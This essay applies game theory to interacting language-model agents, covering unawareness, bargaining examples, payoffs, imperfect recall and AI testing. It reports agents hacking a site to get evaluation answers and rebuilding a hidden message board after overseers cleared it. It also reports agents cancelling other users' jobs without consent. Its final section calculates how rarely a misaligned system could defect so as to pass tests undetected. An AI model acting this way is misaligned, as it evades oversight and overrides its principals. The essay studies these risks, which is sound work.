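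*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* objects that the agents settled their conflict by dropping the instructions of two of the three users. The instructions contradicted one another, so at least two had to fail whatever the agents did, but the users lost the chance to decide which two. Unlike a lockout, the contest picked a winner for a stated reason. However, performance was the agents' criterion, and a user might have wanted Go because everyone on the team could read it.

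### Players who don't know all the moves

Game theorists use the term "unawareness" for a related problem, in which the players themselves don't know every move. *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2007) starts with a game between two players, A and B. A can end the game at once, which gives each player a payoff of 1, or pass the turn to B. B then has two moves, labelled here "share" and "keep". Sharing gives 2 to A and 3 to B. Keeping gives 0 to A and 2 to B.

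If both players know all the moves, A passes and B shares. If it has never occurred to A that B could share, A expects 0 from passing and ends the game. Each player then gets 1, although both could have done better. Passing and sharing is still a Nash equilibrium of the full tree, but A cannot reach it by reasoning.

Doubts about the other player's awareness can have the same effect. Suppose A knows about sharing but thinks there is a probability p that B does not. A's expected payoff is then 2(1 − p) from passing and 1 from ending the game, so A should end the game if p is more than one half, even if B in fact knows every move.

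Halpern and Rêgo replace the single game tree with a collection of trees. One tree, the modeller's, contains everything that can actually happen. Each of the others represents the game as a player sees it at some point, or as one player believes another sees it. For each history in each tree, a function gives the tree that the player to move believes describes the game and the information set that the player believes it has reached.

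In the migration experiment, the Rust agent would start with a game tree with no other players. When its work disappears, it would switch to a tree with saboteurs, and later perhaps to one in which the supposed saboteurs turn out to have conflicting instructions. Halpern and Rêgo's framework can represent all of this, including the agent's mistaken belief about what the others want.

A player now needs a separate strategy for each tree it might believe in. The strategies form a generalized Nash equilibrium if each one is a best response within its own tree. Halpern and Rêgo prove that every game of this kind has such an equilibrium by combining its trees into one ordinary game. In that game, a chance move first selects a tree, and a player who believes in different trees at different times counts as several players. Splitting the player makes sense because a player can't plan for a discovery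 it can't imagine.

Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2012) explain in *Dynamic Unawareness and Rationalizable Behavior* why deleting the moves that a player doesn't know about gives wrong answers. In their example, two friends want to go to a concert together. She prefers Bach, which is worth 3 to her and 1 to him. He prefers Stravinsky, with the numbers reversed. If they go to different concerts, both get 0. There is also a Mozart concert, which he likes best whatever she does, and which is worth 2 to her if they both go.

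Suppose the Mozart concert is out of town, and he can get there only if she lends him her car. If she doesn't lend it, he can infer that she expects more than the payoff of 2 she would have got from Mozart, so she must be going to Bach, and he goes there too. Now suppose the Mozart concert is in town but he has never heard of it, and she doesn't mention it. He again has only Bach and Stravinsky to choose from, but he doesn't know that she gave anything up, so he learns nothing from her silence and may well go to Stravinsky.

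The same reasoning applies to agents that have administrator rights. If the Go agent knows that the Rust agent could lock it out but hasn't, it can take this as a sign of good faith.

Unawareness also differs from certainty that something won't happen. In another of Heifetz and colleagues' examples, an honest expert recommends a policy that makes sense only in a particular situation. A listener who had given that situation probability zero can reconsider and follow the advice, but one who has never conceived of it concludes that the expert has made a strange mistake.

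The theory can change predictions about what sellers will reveal. When all players are fully aware, a seller who can prove facts about a product ends up disclosing them, because buyers read silence as bad news. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper show in *Prudent Rationalizability in Generalized Extensive-Form Games with Unawareness* that this can fail when players are unaware of some possibilities. A buyer's agent that never considers whether the maker has recalled a bike won't notice that the seller's agent hasn't mentioned recalls.

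None of this helps an analyst who has missed a move. Halpern and Rêgo explicitly assume that the modeller knows all the players and moves. In the migration experiment, by contrast, the agents thought of lockouts and contests, but the table included only "insist" and "yield".

Halpern and Rêgo's "virtual move" comes closest to a repair. A player who suspects that an opponent can do something else, without knowing what, adds a branch for it and estimates its payoff. Halpern and Rêgo compare this to a chess program that stops searching at some depth and assigns a score to the position. They introduce virtual moves for players, but an analyst could also add a third option with an estimated payoff to the table above. This would show that the solution may not hold, but not that the agents were about to organize a contest.

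Researchers disagree about whether equilibrium is the right solution. Heifetz and colleagues doubt that it is, because an equilibrium usually represents a settled habit or an agreement, whereas a player who discovers a new move has just been surprised. They prefer rationalizability, which requires only that each player's choices make sense given some reasonable explanation of what the others have done so far. This seems a better fit for agents that meet once, without warning.

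Both theories also assume that players never lose awareness, which is doubtful for an agent that drops old text from its prompt. It is also unclear what awareness means for a language model trained on text about almost everything. A model may be able to explain account lockouts when asked, yet never consider one during a task. Anthropic noticed a similar gap when it tested how models handle unreliable information. The models understood in the abstract that sources have their own incentives, but didn't act on this without prompting. To use either theory, an analyst would have to decide whether awareness means being able to explain a possibility when asked or considering it unprompted during a task.

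### When a short list is enough

A game model needs only the moves that matter for the question being studied, so a missing move is not an error in itself. An analyst who wants to know whether any version of the program will be running after four hours may not care whether the other agents gave up or lost their accounts. But that difference is the main concern when deciding whether it is safe to put three agents on a company's live server.

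A short list of moves is safest when the environment enforces it. In the Colonel Blotto matches described earlier, an agent could only submit three numbers, and the game's code checked them. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* recommends similar restrictions for deployed agents: no administrator rights, fixed limits on resources, and a rule that halts the work and calls a person when instructions conflict. Preventing an agent from locking others out makes it easier to model as well as safer to run.

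Analysts can also leave out a move that would never benefit the agent making it. In the table above, if an agent would lose more than the 3 it gains by locking out the others, the original equilibria remain. But analysts have to think of a move before they can estimate what an agent would lose by making it. Checking which moves agents actually make is not enough, because a move can change the outcome without being made. The friend with the car never lends it, but a model that omits the car would still predict the wrong concert.

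Enforcement can fail too. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, a post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, August 2026) describes how OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. The agents were supposed to work independently, but they used filenames in an internal package manager as a message board to share ways to break in. OpenAI cleared the board without noticing what it was, and the agents eventually set it up again. Anthropic saw a milder version in a pricing experiment, where agents that couldn't communicate directly matched one another's prices through a public listings board.

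## Who the players are and what they want

The payoff table for the migration experiment had three players, one for each copy of the Claude model. An analyst could instead have used a single player, because the same model made every decision. If three people had really asked for Rust, Go and TypeScript, the analyst could also have treated those people as the players, since they would have had more at stake than their agents did.

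An analyst can treat any of four entities as a player in the game. The **model** is the trained network, which may take part in thousands of conversations at once. An **instance** is one running copy of the model, with its own prompt and history. A **team** is a group of instances that share a task. The **principal** is the person or organisation the instances work for.

### One bike, four possible players

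In the bike sale with a hidden value, the bike is worth $30 to the seller and either $70 or $50 to the buyer, with equal probability. The seller's side asks for $60 or $40.

| Ask | Seller's average gain | Buyer's average gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| $40 | 10 | 20 | 30 |

If the seller is the player, the seller asks for $60, and half the time there is no sale. Now suppose one model writes for both sides and gives equal weight to both clients' gains. The price only moves money from one client to the other, so the model sets it at $40, which every buyer accepts.

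An instance may want something else again. If training rewarded it for closing deals, it will ask for $40 because that price always sells, whatever the seller would prefer. Gemp, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers*, print a fruit trade that doesn't fit the principal's interests. Elroy's agent offered a banana for two kiwis, although Elroy valued a banana at 5 and a kiwi at 1, so the offer would cost him 3. Alina, on the other side, had the same valuations, so no trade could have helped them both. (The agent ran on an old model, PaLM 2, and may just have got the sum wrong.)

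Finally, suppose the seller uses a team in which one instance researches buyers and another haggles. The researcher finds out that this buyer values the bike at $50, but the haggler names a price before the researcher's note arrives. If we model the team as a single player, that player knows the value and asks for $40. The real haggler doesn't know it, so it asks for $60 and loses the sale. Teams can also behave differently from their members in other ways. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, found that teams behaved less ethically than single models across 12 tasks.

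*Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) analyses games in which the models are the players. Each model advises many clients, who meet at random and follow its advice, and it tries to maximise their total payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a client who cooperates loses 1 and gives the other client 2. If a model advises a share s of all clients, the other client is also one of its own with probability s. Each time a client cooperates, the model's clients together lose 1 and gain 2s on average, so advising cooperation raises their total payoff if s is above one half.

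Shaki and colleagues give an example in which one model advises 90 percent of clients and another advises the remaining 10 percent. With the payoffs above, the large model tells its clients to cooperate and the small one tells its clients to defect. The large model's clients average 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, while the small model's clients exploit them and average 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. In a game that rewards siding with the majority, the large model's clients do better.

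All this depends on the same model advising clients on both sides. If one company's model advised every seller and another's advised every buyer, the possible outcomes would be the Nash equilibria of the original game. Shaki and colleagues also say that developers mostly optimise today's models to be useful to each user separately, so the idea that a model will trade its clients' interests off against one another is a forecast.

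Running on the same model doesn't make instances act as one player. In an experiment from *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents with identical prompts each sent a job to site A, which could complete six jobs, or site B, which could complete two. They saw evidence that A was working again. In all 24 runs of one condition, all nine Haiku agents chose A. A single player controlling all nine would have sent at least two jobs to B. Separate players should not all have chosen A either, since any one of them could have switched to B and been certain of getting its job completed.

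### Choosing whom to send

If the principals are the players, their most important move may come before the negotiation, when they pick a model and write its prompt. Suppose the bike is worth $70 to the buyer for certain. The buyer can send an agent that can pay any price or one with a $50 limit. The seller can send an agent that always asks for $60 or a flexible one that asks for $40 when it sees a limit and $60 otherwise. Each cell lists the seller's gain first.

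| | Buyer sends a limited agent | Buyer sends a free agent |
|---|---|---|
| Seller sends a fixed agent | 0, 0 | 30, 10 |
| Seller sends a flexible agent | 10, 30 | 30, 10 |

The game has two pure-strategy equilibria, one where the seller's agent is fixed and the buyer's is free, and one where the seller's agent is flexible and the buyer's is limited. Each principal does best when their own agent can't concede and the other side knows it. If the seller's agent can't see the buyer's limit, it still asks for $60 and the buyer loses a bargain.

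Gemp and colleagues set up a prior game of this kind. They trained a small network to imitate an equilibrium solver's choice of instructions, then let two players choose whether to send a language model guided by the network or an unguided one. At an approximate equilibrium, players sent the guided model about 76 percent of the time when trading fruit, but only 44 percent of the time when scheduling meetings. Gemp and colleagues suspect the network's input contained little information about which day to propose.

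Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, study the choice among ten open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They had every pairing of models play each of five one-round games 300 times. One game was Chicken, in which each player dares or swerves and both do badly if both dare. Granite 4.1 8B dared in 96 percent of rounds, while the 3B and 30B versions of the same model never did. Someone choosing between the 8B and the 3B is therefore practically choosing whether to dare or swerve, so the choice of model is itself a game of Chicken.

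The 3B model scored best of the ten models in Chicken, and the 8B model scored worst. Llama 3.3 70B was best at Cournot competition, where firms decide how much to produce, but near the bottom in Chicken. Model size correlated only weakly with performance (0.37).

A deployer sees neither which model the opponent sent nor what another of its own models would have earned, so it can't look up the right model in a table. Mammadli and colleagues tried several ways of learning which model to send during play. The best was a simple method that tries each model according to how likely it seems to be the best, but it still did worse than always using the single best model. A model's popularity also matters because, as *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) warns, users of the same model may inherit the same biases, and an opponent who has learned them can profit from all of those users.

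### One agent each, or one for everyone

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested whether it matters if each principal has a separate agent. They wrote 77 scenarios in four settings where users compete for something:

- **API key:** 4 to 16 researchers share an overnight budget of tokens that is too small for all their jobs.
- **Merge queue:** four users each want a code fix merged before a release, but share one or two machines for testing.
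- **Clinic:** urgent patients need same-day appointments at a fully booked clinic, which means moving routine patients and rebooking them.
- **Personal assistant:** 4, 8 or 16 people share a food order or a booking, and one of them makes an explicit request, such as only wanting a side dish.

In each scenario, either one coordinator served everyone or each user had their own agent. In some runs, the separate agents could message one another. Paliskara and colleagues ran most scenarios 20 times in each arrangement, with up to five models. The table gives results for the two Claude models, with messaging allowed for the separate agents.

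| Setting and measure | Opus 5: coordinator | Opus 5: separate agents | Sonnet 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API key: share of best possible job value | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Merge queue: share of best possible release value | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic: patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the personal assistant setting, the coordinator followed the request about twice as often as the separate agents. Removing messages reduced the API key scores to 7 and 2 percent. It hurt performance little in the clinic, and Opus 5 agents did better there without messages, perhaps because they could still leave notes in patients' records.

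Part of the gap arises because the coordinator has a different goal from the separate agents. The API key score is the total value of all finished jobs, and nobody told the separate agents to maximise that. An agent whose user has only minor jobs gains nothing for that user by stepping aside. The coordinator serves all the users, so it can put the important jobs first. We would therefore expect separate agents to reach a lower total, even if they played very well.

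But selfishness explains only some of what happened. As API key teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66 to 10 percent, which does not look like a best response on behalf of their users. In the merge queue, Opus 5 agents that knew the release manager's priorities did about as well as the best teams, which reached 97 percent and beat the coordinator. In the personal assistant setting, somebody had usually sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had the request in its context when ordering in only 47 to 67 percent of cases. When a guard blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73 percent of failed Opus 5 runs succeeded on a second try, compared with 46 percent without the guard.

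These remedies changed what the agents knew or the order in which they acted, but not what the users wanted, so a game model with only the principals as players would miss the causes. A model that treats the team as a single player would also be wrong, because one agent can have facts that another lacks when it acts. In cases where facts about a clinic patient arrived over several calls and Opus 5 agents missed the deadline, some agent had all the facts by the end 80 percent of the time, but the agent handling the booking had them at its last action only 57 percent of the time.

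The outcome with the best total also isn't always one that each principal would accept. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per API key run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. A coordinator doesn't remove this conflict, because somebody still has to decide how much each user's job counts. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* that developers have implicitly optimised most existing systems for a single dominant user.

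It therefore seems best to model such a setting with the principals' payoffs and the instances' information. The team or the language model should count as a single player only if something, such as a coordinator, actually pools the information and makes the decisions.

### Where the payoffs come from

The simplest source of payoffs is the prompt. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, the prompt gave agents running on Gemini Pro a formula for their profit. The agents moved to the Nash equilibrium when the prompt also told them to maximise profit in the current round only, but changed their moves slowly and cautiously when it told them to maximise total profit over all rounds. If it left out the number of rounds, they seemed to switch at random between the two. So the profit formula alone didn't determine what the agents were trying to do.

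An analyst can also score the outcome by the principal's interests, whatever the agent was aiming for. Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* does this for agents that schedule meetings and buy products. It measures how much value the agent captured for its user and, separately, whether the agent took as much care as a competent negotiator would.

In games like the fruit trade, a language model acts as judge and assigns the payoffs. Gemp and colleagues tested their judge on thousands of short dialogues with known payoffs and counted how often it got the sign of the payoff wrong, for instance by reporting a gain when the player had lost or no trade had happened.

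| Judge | Fruit trades | Meetings |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 S | 46% | 42% |
| PaLM 2 L | 2% | 12% |

In one dialogue that ended on a counter-offer, the larger judge noted that there was no agreement, then scored a made-up swap of Elroy's six kiwis for four blueberries. It used the other player's values for the blueberries and gave Elroy a score of −2. With his own values, the swap would have gained him 6.

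Errors like this can change what a solver recommends. In the bike game, suppose only a quarter of buyers value the bike at $70. Asking for $60 earns the seller 7.5 on average, which is less than the 10 earned by asking for $40. If the judge records a rejected offer as a sale with probability e, asking for $60 appears to earn 7.5 + 22.5e. When e is above 1/9, this exceeds 10 and the solver wrongly recommends $60.

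The PaLM 2 figures are now out of date. For *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1 write 1,535 high-stakes stories with payoffs for six classic games. The payoffs were in the right order for the intended game in all but five stories, but a story can still fail to match its payoffs. GPT-5.1 also screened the stories for such mismatches, while two people classified a sample of only 30.

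Cobben and colleagues also tested a newer judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, on the different task of sorting models' reasoning into categories. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. The judge scored 0.74 and 0.72 against two experts, close to the 0.79 the experts scored against each other, although sorting arguments is not the same as working out who gained from a deal. It is safest to determine outcomes without a judge where possible. Paliskara and colleagues computed all their outcomes from logs. They used Claude judges only for labels such as whether an agent had consented, and did not check those labels against human judgments.

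Payoffs may also come from dispositions the model acquired in training. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) infers such dispositions from models' choices in 38 games and calls them "strategic personalities". These dispositions can work against the principal. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes a 2023 shopping experiment by Phelps and Ranson in which models that stuck more closely to their earlier alignment training could override what the user wanted. In that case, the payoffs given in the prompt differ from those the agent's conduct suggests.

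### The same game in other words

An agent with settled payoffs should play the same game the same way, regardless of how it is described. Lorè and Heydari reported in 2024 that GPT-3.5 often didn't, and that its moves depended heavily on the story around a game, such as whether it was about friends or diplomats. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) found that even labels mattered, since the player called "Agent 1" tended to always defect, while "Agent 2" cooperated more.

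Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) ran a particularly clean version of the test in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*. Their agents played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with penalties. Each player received a penalty of 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector received no penalty and the other player received 10. They multiplied all the penalties by the same number, which ranged from 0.01 to 1,000 across versions of the game. This doesn't change any best response or equilibrium.

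Five commercial models played 10,000 games in five languages, with instructions to be "cooperative" or "selfish". Cooperation changed substantially with the scale of the penalties, often in opposite directions for different models, so the average described none of them. When no penalty was above 1, all five models cooperated more under the "selfish" instruction than under the "cooperative" one. At larger scales, Claude and Gemini cooperated more under the "cooperative" instruction.

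The effect of scale also depended on the language, but that result is harder to interpret because the Chinese and Arabic prompts differed in more than language. They listed penalties and then told the agent to maximise a reward.

Cobben and colleagues instead changed the presentation by adding numerical payoffs to stories that normally describe the stakes in words. With the numbers added, models chose the Nash equilibrium 7.7 percentage points more often in the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, and the best joint outcome 10.6 points less often. The change hardly affected Claude 4.5 Sonnet and a few others, while some models' joint results fell by 15 to 30 points. When given only the payoffs and no story, models defected in about 91 percent of prisoner's dilemmas.

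### An agent with nothing at stake

One might object that these agents have no payoffs. The seller's agent doesn't end up poorer if it sells the bike for only $38, it won't remember the sale, and nothing bad happens to it. On this view, a number in a prompt is just more text, and calling it the agent's payoff makes no more sense than saying that a calculator wants to get the right sum.

The usual reply is that game theory doesn't need anything to be at stake in that sense. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that if someone's choices among gambles are consistent in certain ways, each outcome can be given a number so that the person always picks the gamble with the highest average. The numbers describe the choices and don't have to measure money or pleasure. A company can have them as well as a person.

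*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* shows how one might find such numbers. In one of its games, an agent that produces x while its rival produces y earns 15x − x(x + y). At the Nash equilibrium, both produce 5, but both would do better at 3.75. The paper supposes that the agent maximises its own profit plus θ times its rival's. When one agent cut its output to 4 while the other stayed at 5, this gave

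θ = (15 − 2·4 − 5) / 5 = 0.4.

By round five both agents had reached 3.75 and θ was 1, so each acted as if its rival's profit mattered as much as its own. When the rival later overproduced, the paper set θ to 0 and added a second weight for punishing unequal output. But almost any choice of x corresponds to some θ, and the weights may change every round, so the fit alone can't show that the agent has stable preferences. To show that, the weights must predict choices that the analyst didn't use to find them.

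The framing results are such a test, though some are weaker evidence than they seem. A story about autonomous weapons raises moral considerations that a payoff table alone does not, so an agent that cooperates in the story and defects when shown only the table may be acting consistently in two different games.

Something similar could explain part of the effect of scale. Suppose an agent dislikes betraying its partner as much as it dislikes a penalty of 3 points, whatever the scale. If the original penalties are multiplied by 0.1, defecting in a single round saves it at most 0.4 points, so it cooperates. If they are multiplied by 10, defecting saves it at least 20, so it defects. Han and colleagues say more generally that their prediction of no change holds only if the penalties are all the agent cares about.

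A fixed dislike of betrayal can only reduce cooperation as the payoff scale rises, but cooperation didn't change in the same direction in all five models. Ten-round games allow for more complicated preferences, though it is hard to think of a stable one that would make agents more cooperative when told to be selfish, and only when the numbers are small. A payoff function also doesn't include whether the prompt calls a player "Agent 1" or "Agent 2".

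Payoffs are better suited to describing an agent with one particular prompt than a model in general. When Cobben and colleagues repeated their stories five times, 92 percent of choices matched the model's majority choice for that story. An analyst can use payoffs to describe behavior that consistent, but can't assume that the same payoffs will hold if the prompt changes.

When a principal has clear interests, it is simpler to use those as the agent's payoffs. The bike's buyer wants to pay less in any language, and if the buyer's agent haggles differently when the prices are in cents, that is a mistake with a measurable cost. This doesn't help with agents that pursue something nobody asked for, like the ones that rebuilt their message board after OpenAI cleared it. The analyst has to infer their payoffs from what they do, across as many varied prompts as can practically be tested.

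## What an agent sees, hides and forgets

An analyst can print out almost everything a language-model agent has to go on, which is not possible with a human negotiator. At each step, the model's output depends only on its weights, random sampling and its context window, which is the text that the harness gives it. Two histories that lead to exactly the same context are therefore in the same information set, even if they differ in every other way.

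### What goes into the context

In the bike sale, the seller's agent has three kinds of text in its context. The chat messages are public, because the buyer's agent has them too. The instruction not to sell below $30 is private, and so is the reasoning the agent writes before it replies. If the buyer's limit were $50 instead of $70, the seller's context would be the same until the buyer's agent wrote something different, so the seller's agent would have to treat both buyers alike until then.

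Contexts don't match information sets perfectly. "$55" and "fifty-five dollars" make different contexts, although no sensible player would distinguish them. A model can also fail to use a fact in its context. Kwon notes in *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) that models use text in the middle of a long context least, so an agent may act on less information than its context contains.

A player has perfect recall if all the histories in any one of its information sets contain the same sequence of its own earlier information sets and moves. Ordinary agents often lack it. Suppose the seller's agent promises in its third message to include a lock. If the harness drops the oldest messages when the context fills up, then by message 40 the agent can't tell a history with the promise from one without it. A summary that leaves out the lock has the same effect. A fresh instance that takes over the sale has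 only what the previous one passed on. The buyer's agent may still have the promise on record, and then it has more information about the seller's past moves than the seller's own agent does.

In *Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out that forgetting by design follows predictable rules, which makes it easier to model than human forgetting. But it causes problems for standard equilibrium solvers, which rely on perfect recall to work on one information set at a time.

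To pick a move at an information set, a solver weighs the points in it by how likely each one is. A player who remembers everything made the same moves on the way to all of these points, so its own earlier probabilities multiply every weight by the same factor and cancel out. If the player has forgotten a move, that factor can differ between points and no longer cancels. The player's best current move and its best earlier strategy then depend on each other.

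### The absentminded driver

Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein published the standard example in 1997. A man in a bar plans his drive home on the motorway. The first exit leads to a dangerous area and is worth 0 to him. The second leads home and is worth 4. If he passes both, he has to stay at a motel, which is worth 1. The exits look the same, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another. Both exits are therefore in one information set, and he has to drive on with the same probability at each. An agent that restarts in the middle of a task, with no record of having begun it, has the same problem.

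The driver's expected payoff is

0·(1 − p) + 4·p(1 − p) + 1·p² = 4p − 3p².

The driver's average payoff is highest where its slope, 4 − 6p, is zero, so he should drive on with probability p = 2/3, which earns him 4/3. Without randomizing, the best he can do is always drive on, which earns 1.

Randomising helps the driver only because he forgets. If a player has no opponents and remembers everything, a random strategy's expected payoff is an average of the payoffs from definite plans, so it can't be higher than the best of them. The driver's best plan would be to pass the first exit and take the second, for a payoff of 4. His forgetting prevents him from carrying out that plan reliably, but if he randomises afresh at each exit, he follows it two times in nine. This works only because he can meet the same information set twice on one trip, a condition called absentmindedness. A lone player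 who merely forgets an earlier move gains nothing by randomising.

Copies of one model can be in the driver's position even if none of them has forgotten anything. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a recommendation system that runs on many phones without constant contact with the operator. With a fixed rule, the system would show every user the same content and learn little, so it should randomise on each phone. The nine Haiku agents that all sent their jobs to site A had a similar problem. If each had picked site B with probability one quarter, the two sites would have completed about 7.4 jobs on average instead of six.

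The driver also has to judge how likely it is that the exit he has reached is the first. With p = 2/3, he reaches the first exit on every trip and the second on two trips in three, so three-fifths of the exits he meets are first exits. Exiting now earns an expected 3/5·0 + 2/5·4 = 1.6. Driving on at the first exit is worth 2, because he then exits at the second with probability 1/3, so driving on now also earns 3/5·2 + 2/5·1 = 1.6. Since both choices earn the same, he has no reason to change his plan.

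Philosophers disagree about whether to count exits in this way. The calculation above uses causal decision theory, in which the driver assumes that changing his choice now does not change his choice at the other exit. In evidential decision theory, he assumes that he would make the same change at both exits, and he forms his beliefs differently. Under either approach, the plan that looks best from the bar is an equilibrium at the exits.

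The reverse does not hold. Suppose an agent has to choose A or B twice and forgets its first choice. It gets 1 for choosing A both times, 2 for choosing B both times and 0 for a mismatch. If it always chooses A, changing a single choice would reduce its payoff from 1 to 0. Always choosing A is therefore a causal equilibrium, even though always choosing B would give the agent 2.

### Solving games with forgetful players

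With two players, a game may have no equilibrium. Tewolde and colleagues' 2024 paper describes a penalty shoot-out in which the shooter picks a side before the whistle and again just before kicking, having forgotten the first choice. A shot counts only if the two choices match. Suppose a goal is worth 1 to the shooter and −1 to the goalkeeper, and any other outcome is worth 0 to both.

If the shooter favors one side, the goalkeeper dives that way, and the shooter should switch. If the shooter favors neither side, the shooter's two choices often fail to match, and the shooter scores at most one time in four. Always picking the same side would score at least half the time against a goalkeeper who dives each way equally often, but then the goalkeeper would dive to that side.

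Nash's theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes a player can toss a coin once to pick a whole plan, such as "left both times", and then follow it. A shooter who can't remember the first choice can't remember the coin toss either. An agent could write the result in a file, but that would give it the memory this case rules out.

Forgetting also makes games much harder to solve. In the table, "polynomial time" means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the tree's size. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time. In a zero-sum game, each player's gain is the other's loss.

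| Task | Perfect recall | Imperfect recall |
|---|---|---|
| Find the best strategy for a lone player | polynomial time | NP-hard |
| Solve a two-player zero-sum game | polynomial time | NP-hard, even if only one player forgets |
| Decide whether there is a Nash equilibrium | there always is one | complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class believed to be harder than NP, even with a small error allowed |

A causal equilibrium is easier to find. With a single player, an algorithm can compute one to moderate precision in polynomial time, because it only has to reach a strategy that no small change improves.

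*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents the first benchmark for such problems, with 61 instances, and compares several ways of solving them. Gurobi, a commercial program that guarantees the best strategy if it finishes, finished only 17 instances, all with small trees.

The most successful methods belonged to a family called regret matching. For each move at each information set, these methods keep a running total of how much better the move would have done than the current strategy. They choose moves in proportion to the positive totals, so moves with totals of 3, 1 and −2 get probabilities of 3/4, 1/4 and 0.

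One version of regret matching, RM⁺, converged on 55 instances and reached the best value found by any method on 43. Ordinary gradient descent converged on 44 and reached the best value found on 27. On a problem with about four million points in the tree, RM⁺ took 7 minutes and gradient descent took 45. A more elaborate gradient method, AMSGrad, converged on 60 instances, but Tewolde and colleagues gave it the best of 27 settings for each problem, whereas regret matching needs no tuning. In the published results, the faster methods reached the best possible value wherever Gurobi established it, though they are not guaranteed to do so in general.

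These problems come with their payoffs already filled in, which a tree of emails does not.

### Battleship without a record

One type of problem in the benchmark resembles Battleship, except that the player forgets its misses. A player who understands this knows that it may have already tried a cell that looks untouched, and can spread its shots at random.

Kwon tested language models in such a situation, using a small version of Battleship in which the models lost the record of their own shots between turns. Frontier models then repeated an earlier shot 77 to 91 percent of the time, and they never declined to shoot. Claude Opus's average number of hits fell from 6.75 to 0.375.

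Losing the record does not force a player to do this badly. On a grid of 100 cells, 30 random shots land on 26 different cells on average, so only about 13 percent are repeats (the share is higher on a smaller grid). The models probably repeated themselves because they saw much the same context each turn and tended to choose the same cells. In game theory, a forgetful player still knows the rules, including the rule that it forgets, but these agents played as if each turn were the first.

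A note that keeps a wrong answer without the data behind it can be worse than no note. In another of Kwon's experiments, a model adding up seven notebooks at $4 and nine pens at $2 is falsely told that the pens come to $27, so it arrives at $55 instead of $46. Software then shortens the conversation to a note, and a fresh session gets the note along with a warning that the pens' total is wrong. If the note keeps the items and prices, the model can work out the right total. If it keeps only the $55, the model can't, and four of the eight models tested tended to repeat the wrong figure with confidence. With an empty note, they more often said that they didn't know.

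Whether this does any damage depends partly on which actions are available to the models. Kwon gave models a note of the second kind in a simulated customer-service job and required them to act. When they could transfer the case to a person, four frontier models exchanged the wrong item in at most 7 percent of cases. Without that option, three of the four did so in 47 to 92 percent of cases, while Claude Opus 4.8 mostly refused to act.

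An agent that forgets can also be useful. *Conditional Recall* (2025) proposes running agents in trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a processor that even the machine's owner can't read. Inside one, two agents could reveal that the bike is worth $30 to the seller and $70 to the buyer. If they failed to agree, the hardware would delete what they had learned, so neither side could use it in the next negotiation. People can't prove that they have forgotten something, and neither can an ordinary program, since its owner may have kept a copy.

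### Tests that look like real use

An evaluator who wants to know how an agent will behave once deployed also benefits if the agent forgets. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes testing as a game between an evaluator and an AI system that may be misaligned, meaning it has goals its developer does not want.

The evaluator first gives a task to one copy of the system. The copy either complies or defects, for example by writing code with a hidden security hole. If it defects, the evaluator doesn't deploy the system and both get 0. If it complies, the evaluator can deploy a second copy, which gets a real task that looks just like the test. A misaligned system gets 1 for defecting on the real task. The second copy has no memory of the test, so the two decision points form one information set.

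This is the absentminded driver problem again. Complying corresponds to driving on, failing the test to taking the first exit, and defecting in real use to taking the second. If complying in real use is worth a quarter as much to the system as defecting, the system does best by complying with probability 2/3.

Now suppose a company runs 1,000 tests and deploys the system for 10,000 tasks only if it passes them all. Let d be the probability that a misaligned system defects on any one task, and let u be its payoff for complying with a real one. It does best to maximise

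(1 − d)¹⁰⁰⁰ × [d + (1 − d)u] × 10,000.

If u is 0, the best d is 1/1,001. The system then has a 37 percent chance of passing every test, and if it passes, it defects on about ten of 10,000 tasks. A company that initially gave a 50 percent probability that the system was misaligned should still give 27 percent after a perfect score. If the company had wrongly assumed that any misaligned system defects on a fixed 1 percent of tasks, its estimate would have fallen below 1 in 20,000.

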